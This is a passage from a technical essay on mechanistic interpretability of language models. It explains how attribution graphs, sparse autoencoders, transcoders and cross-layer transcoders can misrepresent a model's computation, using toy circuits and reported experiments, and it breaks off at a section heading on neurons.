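Here y is the quantity of interest, and 1 or 0 marks a module as active or inactive. For the logit of "English", the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the effects add up. The interaction is positive when the modules' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when it is smaller.

The result depends on the choice of y. If "English" competes with one other token whose logit stays at 4, its probability is 0.02 with neither module, 0.12 with either one and 0.50 with both. The interaction is then 0.28 for the probability but zero for the logit.

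The edges of an attribution graph do not show whether two inputs interact. For example, when a and b are both 1, the graphs for ReLU(a + b − 1) and ReLU(a + b) each have two edges of weight 1, because the functions differ only in the bias, which the edges leave out. But if one input is removed, the first function outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

| Later feature | Neither input | Only a | Only b | Both inputs | Interaction |
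|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(a + b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

ReLU(a + b − 1) behaves like an AND gate, since it needs both inputs. If "say Austin" worked this way, neither "Texas" nor "say a capital" would activate it alone. The size of a single ablation's effect can't distinguish this from ReLU(a + b), because when a and b are both 1, removing either input lowers both functions by 1. Removing both inputs lowers ReLU(a + b) by 2, as adding the two effects predicts, but lowers ReLU(a + b − 1) by only 1.

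### Redundancy and self-repair

If the output is min(1, a + b) and both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is enough by itself. Only removing both reduces it to 0. Ablating one input at a time therefore suggests that the output depends on neither, even though it depends entirely on a and b.

Gradients miss the dependency too. A network can compute the OR of two binary features, a and b, with one neuron, as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). When both inputs are 1, the neuron is off and both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients are also zero if only one input varies at a time, because the other keeps the output at 1 along the whole path. A graph built from any of these estimates would leave out both features.

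Self-repair also hides a dependency, but it does so because a later part of the model compensates for the ablation. Suppose the output is a + b, where b = ReLU(1 − a). Normally a is 1 and b is 0. Setting a to 0 raises b to 1, so the output stays the same. An attribution graph for the normal run would omit b because it is inactive.

| Edit | Redundancy: min(1, a + b) | Self-repair: a + ReLU(1 − a) |
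|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove a | 1 | 1 |
| Remove b | 1 | 1 |
| Remove a and hold b at its normal strength | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |

Removing both features, a and b, reveals the dependency under either self-repair or redundancy. Removing a while holding b at its normal strength reveals it only under self-repair, because b can no longer rise to compensate. Under redundancy, b is already strong enough to produce the output. Recording b while a is removed also helps distinguish the two cases, since b changes only under self-repair.

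Self-repair may explain why, in the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues needed to edit fewer attention heads when they froze the others. But freezing the rest of the model also blocks an edit's indirect effects, as it did in the "accountant" test. A larger effect under freezing suggests that the frozen parts normally compensate for the edit, while a smaller one suggests that they normally carry its effect.

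Ablating similar features as a group can reveal redundancy if the group contains all the alternatives. This may be one reason Deng and colleagues had more success with whole modules than with single features. Testing every combination is usually impractical. A graph with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and testing pairs may not be enough. If an output is min(1, a + b + c) and each input is at least 1, removing any two inputs has no effect, so only removing all three reveals the dependency.

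### Predicting the effect of removing several features

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested random combinations of SAE features. For each prompt, they selected the 16 strongest features at one layer and token position. They kept each feature with a probability of one half, subtracted the contributions of the others, and left everything else unchanged, including the error term. They recorded the model's output for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, fitted a prediction formula to 256 of them, and tested it on the other 128.

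Their first-order formula starts with a constant and adds one fixed effect for each feature kept. The pairwise formula also has a term for each of the 120 pairs. They measure the failure of additivity by

SAR₁ = variance that the first-order formula leaves unexplained / total variance

where the variance is across subsets for the same prompt. SAR stands for "SAE additivity residual".

In the two-input examples, SAR₁ is 0 for ReLU(a + b). For ReLU(a + b − 1), the best first-order prediction is −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, which is wrong by 0.25 in all four cases and leaves a third of the variance unexplained. SAR₁ is also one third for min(1, a + b), so it can't show whether both features must be active or either one is enough, but the sign of the pairwise term can.

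Each fitted effect is an average over many combinations of the other features, so it can differ from the effect of ablating that feature alone on the normal run. For min(1, a + b), the fitted effect of each input is 0.5, but ablating either one alone has no effect when both are active. A low SAR₁ is therefore not evidence that the results of single ablations can be added up.

Ma and colleagues studied six behaviours in three models, with 1,000 prompts for each combination. The table gives the median SAR₁ as a percentage.

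| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral 7B, layer 24 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Identifying an indirect object | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing two numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

First-order predictions captured at least 90 per cent of the variance on a typical prompt in every setting. They also ranked the held-out subsets well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual outputs. But for 5 to 13 per cent of subsets, depending on the setting, they were wrong about whether removing the subset would raise or lower the output.

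Adding the pairwise terms raised the average rank correlation to 0.996, with improvement in all 18 settings, and reduced the errors of direction to between 2 and 11 per cent. Formulas with 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms instead of the pairs did worse in every setting, so the improvement does not come just from having more terms.

Features usually combined much less additively in early layers. For copying a name in Mistral, SAR₁ was 18 per cent at layer 8 and 2 per cent at layer 24. In GPT-2 small, it fell from 30 per cent at layer 4 to 1 per cent at layer 10. Llama was an exception on this task, with SAR₁ rising from 20 per cent at layer 8 to 26 per cent at layer 27. An edit in an early layer usually passes through more nonlinear steps, so its effects can interact at more points. Results from later layers are therefore a poor guide to how features near the start of a graph combine.

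Ma and colleagues also checked whether the additivity came from the SAE's features or only from the later layers. They mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that had the same total and spanned the same directions. Removing subsets of the original features gave a lower median SAR₁ than removing subsets of the mixed contributions in all 18 settings. In Mistral, the medians were 2.2 and 12.0 per cent for subject-verb agreement, but 6.5 and 6.6 per cent for comparing numbers. This suggests that SAE features often match units that the later layers use fairly independently, although the test measures only the model's output, not how these features affect one another.

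Researchers cannot use reconstruction error to decide whether adding feature effects is safe. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, prompts with a higher SAR₁ tended to have more errors of direction, but prompts with worse reconstruction did not.

Adding effects worked much less well for steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama 3.1 8B, each in a different layer, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions for 1,024 combinations. The first-order formula left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained and had a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 39 per cent and 0.78 for the pairwise formula.

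Effects could be less additive in this experiment than in the subset removals because features in earlier layers can change the activations that later edits add to, and because accuracy changes abruptly when one answer overtakes another. Adding pairwise terms raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 for law, where the 137 coefficients may have overfit the 512 combinations used for fitting.

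## Does the graph describe the model or the dictionary?

Steering a "Nigeria" module or ablating a "Texas" feature tests units that come from a dictionary. How that dictionary was trained partly determines which units exist and which steps lie between them. A graph can therefore predict a model's outputs correctly and still describe a computation the model does not perform.

This problem became more serious when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes the move as a change from modelling representation to modelling computation. If an SAE's features are understandable and add up to the activation, they are a valid account of what the activation contains, even if another set of features would do equally well. A transcoder approximates a function, and different procedures can compute the same function, as sorting algorithms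 do. If a transcoder uses a different procedure from the layer it replaces, its graph misdescribes the model, and the transcoder may also give wrong outputs on text unlike its training data.

Olah notes that the two procedures can differ only to a limited extent, because each transcoder has to predict the residual stream after a single nonlinear step. Two sorting programs that had to hold the same data in memory after every step would probably be the same program. But Olah also shows that a transcoder can go wrong even within one layer.

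### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's example is a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most inputs are zero at any time, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network learns almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then adds a data point, p, in which the first three inputs are 1 and the others are 0, and makes it 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder now learns an extra feature that is active on p and writes p to the output. It also rotates its features for the first three inputs so that they are inactive on p. The network processes p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised a data point that the network has not.

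An exaggerated version with three inputs, none of them negative, shows what goes wrong. The transcoder has a memorising feature

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

which adds its value to all three outputs, and three ordinary features such as

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

each of which adds its value to one output.

| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
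| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The transcoder's output is correct on the repeated point and whenever only one input is active. These cases make up most of the training data. A graph for the input (1, 1, 1) would show every output depending on all three inputs, even though each output in the network depends on only one.

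The sparsity penalty favours memorisation because the memorising transcoder rebuilds p with one active feature, while the correct one needs three. This advantage applies every time p appears, but the errors occur only on rare combinations. In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the share of repeated data and the strength of the sparsity penalty. Language models' training text contains many repeated passages, so real transcoders can also combine repeated data with a sparsity penalty.

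Language models do memorise text, and a transcoder that copies this behaviour is correct. But a feature for the whole phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas" might reflect a memorised answer in the model, or it might only let the transcoder use slightly fewer active features. Good reconstruction is compatible with both, which makes them difficult to tell apart. Olah presents the note as very preliminary. It shows that the fault can occur but does not measure how often.

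### Matching the Jacobian

The third row of the table suggests a remedy. Lowering the first input by 0.1 should change only the first output, but in the transcoder it changes all three. The Jacobian, or table of derivatives, captures this difference. Near p, the two Jacobians are:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1, network / transcoder | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Output 2, network / transcoder | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
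| Output 3, network / transcoder | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians, ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖², to the training objective. In this example, the difference is 6. Full Jacobians would take too much compute for a large model, so Olah multiplies both by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the right answer on average. In the absolute-value network, the new term removed the memorising feature, but the features for the three repeated inputs remained slightly misaligned.

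A transcoder can match the Jacobian without learning the mechanism, by adding features with large weights and very negative biases. These features contribute large derivatives but are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah found that the tanh penalty used for CLTs makes it harder to match the Jacobian this way. An exact match may also be the wrong target. If a model in superposition spreads a feature over ten neurons, those neurons also respond weakly to other things. The layer's Jacobian includes these side effects, which an explanation should probably leave out.

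Sparsity also limits how closely a transcoder's Jacobian can match the layer's. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, point out that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian, the number of independent directions in which its output can respond, is at most the number of active features. If a layer passed 100 directions through equally and a transcoder had 25 active features, the cosine similarity between their Jacobians could not exceed 0.5 (√(25/100)). Real layers respond more strongly to some directions than others, so a transcoder can do better by covering the strongest ones. But in the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*, larger transcoders seemed to match the true Jacobian less well. In Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured a similarity of only about 0.3 for a GemmaScope transcoder.

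Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replace transcoder features with sparsely active linear transforms. An active transform applies a small matrix to the residual stream instead of writing one fixed vector, so a few active transforms can respond in many directions. They matched the Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units. The transforms don't provide concepts to use as nodes, so a graph still needs SAEs for its nodes and uses the transforms to label its edges. Some transforms had unclear roles, such as one that is active on the word "is".

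Addition illustrates what is at stake. Transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku contain "lookup" features, for example one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues regard this as accurate in a sense but inefficient, because other research suggests that models represent numbers in a geometric structure that supports simpler operations. *Circuit Tracing* gives a reason why some intermediate step is unavoidable. If a feature's score s is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, then

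s(1+4) + s(2+3) = s(1+3) + s(2+4)

If a feature is active on both problems that add up to 5, the total on the left is positive, so the feature must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4. No unit of this kind can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers. This limit applies to the model's neurons as well as the transcoder's features, but the model's intermediate step may not consist of the same lookups as the transcoder's.

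There is also evidence in favour of transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model in which each MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder's output vectors were closer to the true ones than an SAE's, with an average cosine similarity 52.6 per cent higher. This is a favourable case, because the model's design suits sparse methods unusually well, but it shows that predicting a layer's output from its input can help to find the units that the layer uses.

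### A circuit with a missing step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have more freedom than ordinary transcoders because their features can write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study by Georg Lange and colleagues listed at ICML 2026, shows how this freedom allows a CLT to leave out a step in the model's computation.

Lange and colleagues built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

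e = ReLU(a − b − 1)  
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)  
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)  
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)  
i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If only one XOR is true, the sum in the last line is 1 − 1 and i is 0. The inputs, the intermediate values and the answer each have their own direction in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. It used about two active features per input in the first layer and none in the second. Only eight of its features were ever active. Four detected the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and the other four detected cases where one XOR is false.

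A simplified feature of the first kind is

k = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

which is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. It adds 1 to e and g in the first layer's output and 1 to i in the second layer's output. The resulting graph goes from the inputs to k and from k to i. It has no edge from e or g to i, although in the network i depends on nothing else.

Interventions expose the error. The table compares the network with a CLT made of four features like k:

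| Intervention on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) | i in the network | i in the CLT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate the second layer's own neuron or features | 0 | 1 |
| Remove e, f, g and h from what the second layer reads | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows that the network needs its second-layer neuron, although the CLT has no active feature there. The third row shows that the two layers don't work in parallel, since cutting the connection between them changes the answer. This matters because consecutive layers sometimes do work in parallel on the same feature, like one large layer, and CLTs exist partly to represent such a feature once. In that case, the output that k writes to the second layer could stand for the neuron's share of the work, and the lack of an active feature there would not be an error.

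Per-layer transcoders did not show this error. They also rebuilt the network perfectly, and their second-layer features took only the intermediate values e, f, g and h as input.

### Why the shortcut costs so little

The CLT penalty depends on the length of a feature's combined decoder, which joins its output vectors for all layers into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √4, or 2. Four separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of 4. The tanh function increases the single feature's advantage. With a scale of 1, its penalty is tanh(2), or 0.96, while the four separate features have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1), or 3.05. In a TopK CLT, additional decoders add no penalty, because TopK limits only the number of active features.

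Some first-layer features must already be active to reconstruct the first layer's output. Giving them decoders for later layers therefore adds less to the sparsity penalty than activating new features there. The training objective rewards accurate outputs and few active features, but has no term for preserving the intermediate steps.

A shortcut does need a larger dictionary as the number of input pairs grows. With n pairs joined by AND, the original design needs 2n + 1 neurons, while a one-step lookup needs 2ⁿ features, one for each combination that makes the answer true. Two pairs require five neurons or four features, while ten require 21 neurons or 1,024 features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such lookups may be infeasible for more complex computations, in which case a CLT would have to keep the intermediate steps. But a dictionary with millions of features can hold many such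 lookups, and the sparsity penalty applies only to active features.

Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the length of each of a feature's decoders separately and adding the lengths up, so that writing to four layers would carry the same penalty as four features. They had not tested this, and in an informal trial on Qwen3, the spread of active features over the layers changed little. Another option is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would also reduce the number of layer-to-layer decoders from about 3,200 to about 400, but features could still skip layers within the window.

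### Evidence from language models

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same bias in GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on the same text, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which they also trained jointly, had similar numbers of active features across layers, so the imbalance does not simply reflect the activations.

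One study of Gemma 2 2B used published dictionaries to build graphs for memorised passages, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences, then added up the positive edges from each layer's features. Every layer contributed a similar amount with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of the total came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

These results fit the argument about the penalty, but they do not show that the CLT is wrong. A CLT is supposed to merge repeated copies of a feature into the layer where it first appears, which also moves contributions to earlier layers. A feature that persists from the first layer to the tenth looks the same as a shortcut past the layers in between. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different research groups, so other differences in training may have contributed. The imbalance is not inevitable, since the CLT that Zhuo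 and colleagues trained with a shared budget for all layers had more active features than average in the middle of the model.

*Circuit Tracing* gives a more specific example. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen analogy, the chain of Copenhagen features activates a Denmark feature, and then the city and country features reinforce each other. The shorter CLT graph does not show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if it also happens in the model, the CLT is unfaithful there.

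The two methods differ most clearly on the text of the MIT software licence, which appears in many code files. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Based on this graph, the model appears to apply general grammar and add some memorised information about the licence. In the CLT graph, the feature promoting "sell" receives most of its input from features in the first two layers, many of which only identify single words. This looks like pure memorisation, and Lange and colleagues found nothing in the CLT graph that corresponds to the verb-list features.

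Lange and colleagues tested whether those features are specific to the licence. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Negative steering of the features changed "sell" to "selling". On a licence the researchers had invented, the same edit moved the predictions from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing".

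This is good evidence that the model has a general direction for verb forms that the CLT graph leaves out. As with other steering results, it is weaker evidence about what the model uses when it completes the licence. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT might be right in this case and that the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Ablating the verb-list features on the original prompt, rather than steering them to negative values, would test more directly whether the model relies on them there.

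### Missed features and new inputs

One objection to the licence example is that the CLT simply missed a feature, as any dictionary might. Lange replied that the training objective encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers, which is the point of the study. The XOR network supports this reply, since its CLT had many unused features and reconstructed the activations easily. It is unknown how often this incentive causes CLTs to miss features in language models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives a further hint, which it describes as preliminary. In two open CLTs, the features that wrote most to later layers tended to be those least like any of the model's neurons.

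Another objection is that an unfaithful graph matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. On this view, the study should have tested the XOR network on values other than 1 and −1. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should do well on such a test but denied that passing it is enough to show faithfulness. Two programs could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication.

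The XOR network itself illustrates Lange's reply. The four features like k give

i = ReLU(|a − b| + |c − d| − 3)

for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. The two-step network gives exactly the same value throughout that range. No test of outputs within the range could distinguish the two circuits, but removing e, f, g and h from the second layer's input distinguishes them at once.

Which view is right depends on what the graph is used for. The one-step circuit is enough to forecast outputs on similar inputs, but the correct steps are needed to tell whether a model calculates an answer or looks it up, or to predict the effect of editing one layer. The route claim also requires the correct steps. Comparing how the replacement and original models respond to perturbations, as Ameisen and colleagues did, can therefore reveal errors that don't show up in reconstruction scores.

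### Features that are too narrow

Even if a dictionary preserves every step, it may divide concepts in an unhelpful way. One example is feature splitting, where a broad concept breaks up into several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the CLT grew. As a result, the graphs for two prompts can have different nodes even if the model uses the same mechanism on both.

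Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stops being active in certain cases, and a more specific feature takes over its role there. For example, a "US cities" feature may not be active on New York and Los Angeles. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a feature for words starting with S might be active on 95 per cent of such words and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent.

The cause is again sparsity. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained an SAE on artificial data with four known features, one of which occurred only when another did. The SAE learned a general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was present, and a specific feature whose direction combined both. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in this situation.

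In a two-dimensional example, (1, 0) is the direction for "US city" and (0, 1) is the direction for what is special about New York. Boston gives the activation (1, 0) and New York gives (1, 1). An SAE could describe New York with two features of strength 1, or with a single "New York" feature along (1, 1)/√2. The single feature reduces the number of active features from two to one and their total strength from 2 to about 1.41.

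If a later feature, "mayor", reads the first coordinate, it responds to every US city, including New York, in exactly the same way.

| Prompt and dictionary | "US city" | "New York" | Edge from "US city" to "mayor" | Edge from "New York" to "mayor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, either dictionary | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| New York, separate features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New York, with absorption | 0 | 1.41 | None | 1 |

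Absorption removes the true edge from "US city" to "mayor" on the New York prompt. The graph then seems to show that the model has learned a separate fact about New York, although the model uses the same general connection as it does for Boston.

Ablation does not reveal the mistake. Removing the "New York" feature subtracts (1, 1), so "mayor" falls from 1 to 0, as the misleading edge predicts. Removing "US city" has no effect because the feature is already off. A better test starts from a direction found without the dictionary. *SAEBench* trains a probe to recognise a word's first letter from the model's activations. It then looks for words on which the probe is correct but the main SAE feature for that letter accounts for too little of the signal. In the example, a probe for US cities would read 1 on New York while the "US city" feature contributed 0.

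Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, reverse absorption by moving shared content back to the general feature. The "New York" feature contributes 1.41 × (1, 1)/√2, which equals (1, 0) + (0, 1). Assigning the first part to "US city" restores the missing edge without changing the reconstruction. Shen and colleagues must first identify which features are general versions of others, and they note that co-activation and redundancy can falsely suggest such relations. Their method therefore compares whole sets of candidate parent features, and keeps a child feature only if it improves the reconstruction beyond what its parents provide.

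It is unclear how much absorption affects transcoder graphs. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues list it among the problems that transcoders can introduce, while *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that neither splitting nor absorption appears in its transcoders by default. The extent may depend on the training method, so a result for one dictionary may not hold for another.

### Grouping features into supernodes

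Researchers often deal with splitting by grouping related features into supernodes, as Lindsey and colleagues did for "Texas" and "say Austin". Grouping can also partly correct for absorption. If a reader puts "New York" and "US city" into one supernode for cities, the supernode has the same edge to "mayor" on both prompts.

But grouping makes the finished diagram depend on human judgement as well as on the model. Ameisen and colleagues may group features by the text that activates them, the words they promote or their edges, depending on the claim they are making. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They tried to automate grouping by clustering features but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed, and they think grouping by hand probably loses information.

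Combining features with opposite effects can lose information. If two features respond to the same word and add 1 and −1 to the same output, their supernode has a total effect of zero, even though each feature affects the output. *ADAG* (2026), a method for grouping features automatically, often found features with similar inputs and opposing effects. It therefore measures how similar two features are in both their inputs and their effects, and treats a negative similarity as zero. It then takes the harmonic mean of the two values, which is zero if either value is zero, so similar inputs alone don't make two features count as similar.

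*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) names features by fixed rules, based on the words where they are most active, and merges features with the same role and name. To test a group, it suppresses the features for one entity and amplifies those for another. It then compares the effect with that of an equally large edit to the most influential features, whatever their names. This control is useful because any edit to influential features might change the answer. If editing the named group works no better than the control, the group's label adds nothing to the explanation.

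Automatic grouping also leaves much of a graph unexplained. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model sorted the features in 100 graphs about state capitals. The graphs averaged 44.6 transcoder features, of which 26.8 ended up in supernodes. The choice of units also changed the apparent steps. For "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" supernode, but a graph built from the model's own neurons did not. If an intermediate concept is missing from a graph, that is therefore weak evidence that the model skips it.

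### What the error terms carry

Anything that a dictionary fails to describe ends up in its error terms. In an attribution graph, these act as unexplained constants. The earlier equations for "Dallas" (D), "Texas" (T) and "Austin" (A) show what this hides:

T = 0.8D  
A = 0.5T + 0.1D

If the dictionary has no "Texas" feature and D is 1, an error node supplies the missing 0.4. The graph is then A = 0.1D + 0.4, which gives the correct value of 0.5. But it predicts that ablating "Dallas" will lower A to 0.4, whereas in the model A falls to 0. The graph therefore omits four-fifths of A's dependence on "Dallas".

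Error terms account for a large share of the influence in real graphs, even with Zhuo and colleagues' improved CLT. Larger dictionaries reduce the error but may not eliminate it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes earlier findings that SAE error approaches a constant above zero as dictionary size grows. One suggested reason is that activations contain denser structure that a few active features cannot capture.

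The same paper found that a linear transformation of the original activation can predict a large fraction of an SAE's error vector, and that the size of a small SAE's error on a token predicts the size of a large SAE's error on the same token. The errors are therefore not random noise, but a predictable error need not contain a missing concept. If an SAE always returned 90 per cent of the activation x, its error would be exactly 0.1x, which a linear transformation predicts perfectly. The part of the error that no linear transformation predicts may be harder to turn into ordinary features.

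Some of the error depends on the training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text only. Their errors were smaller and less linearly predictable than those of the general-purpose GemmaScope SAEs, which suggests that the general SAEs had left out medical features that a dictionary could have learned. The specialised SAEs still left some error, but for a graph about a narrow subject, a specialised dictionary may turn some error nodes into readable ones.

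Error terms can also carry information that later features depend on. In Gemma 2 2B, faithfulness falls to 0.13 when the residual-stream error terms at the last word of subject-verb agreement prompts are set to their average values in all but the last two layers. Restoring the 25 most important features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their normal strengths brings faithfulness back to roughly 0.8, so most of what the error terms contribute seems to reach the output through those features. A graph without error nodes would show the features but not where their information came from. The missing part could be several undiscovered features or one feature that the model builds up gradually over many layers. These ablations do not distinguish between these possibilities.

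## Checking a graph against the model's neurons and weights

A dictionary can add steps the model lacks or leave out steps it takes. One check is to look for the same steps in the model's own MLP neurons and the weights that connect them. An edge between two neurons cannot be an artefact of a trained dictionary. A graph of neurons also needs no error nodes for the MLP layers, because the neurons' contributions account for everything those layers compute from their input.

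Such an edge can still mislead. Its size is estimated from gradients and may be inaccurate, and someone has to decide what each neuron does. If a neuron labelled "Texas" responds to the whole American South, the explanation is wrong even though the edge is real.

### Smaller circuits of neurons

In many recent language models, each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, g and u, and has the activation

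h = g · σ(g) · u

where σ(g) rises from 0 to 1 as g increases. The first two factors act as a gate, which is nearly closed when g is very negative. The neuron then adds h · w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. Because u can be negative, the same neuron can add either w or −w.

In 2024, Marks and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement needed far more neurons than SAE features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, made two changes, and found that circuits of neurons could be about as small as circuits of SAE features.

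One change was what they counted as a neuron. They point out that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, whereas they used the activations h. Llama's MLP output has 4,096 coordinates, and a single active neuron typically changes almost all of them, so what they count as one unit could count as thousands in the earlier comparisons. The activations are also special because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, while nothing comparable ties the model's computation to individual output coordinates. Using activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

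Arora and colleagues also changed how they scored the neurons. Integrated gradients left neuron circuits somewhat larger than SAE circuits, so they used RelP instead. RelP fixes the attention patterns, the factors that rescale the residual stream, and the gate's σ(g) at their values on the prompt, then multiplies each neuron's change in activation by the resulting gradient. It needs one backward pass, whereas their integrated gradients needed ten.

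RelP also halves the gradient wherever two quantities multiply. Suppose that g · σ(g) is 2 and u is 3, so the activation is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, a total of 12. Halving the gradients gives 3 for each, so the scores add up to the activation. But they don't necessarily predict the effect of an ablation. If an earlier neuron supplies all of u and contributes to nothing else, RelP gives it a score of 3, although removing it would lower the activation by 6.

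Using the original model, Arora and colleagues selected circuits on 300 pairs of prompts for each of the four sentence structures and tested them on 40 others. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 459,000 neurons Llama has at every token position.

The hundredfold gap between activations and outputs appeared within Llama, so the larger, newer model does not explain the whole difference from 2024. The SAE circuits could include error terms as nodes, so the comparison did not put SAEs at a disadvantage. But the neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they show which neurons are enough when the attention layers run as usual.

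To select edges, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. They scored edges by both the total and the direct effect of one neuron on another, and found that scoring by direct effect selected better edges. About 100,000 of these edges preserved over 80 per cent of the model's preference. A circuit with few nodes can therefore still have far too many edges for a person to read.

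### Dallas, Texas and Austin again

Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They chose 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the ones Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

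The match is partly due to selection, because the researchers knew the earlier result and left out more than 200 neurons. The group names also fit some neurons only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described in terms of words ending in "un".

Their interventions are better evidence. Steering changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Rescaling the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. One would expect this if the model had already found the state but then failed to retrieve its capital.

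These results show that the intermediate step can appear without a dictionary. They do not confirm the graph for Haiku, which is a different model. The finding also does not hold for every question and method. For the question about Burlington, a neuron graph in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* had no "Vermont" group.

### The case for neurons in autumn 2026

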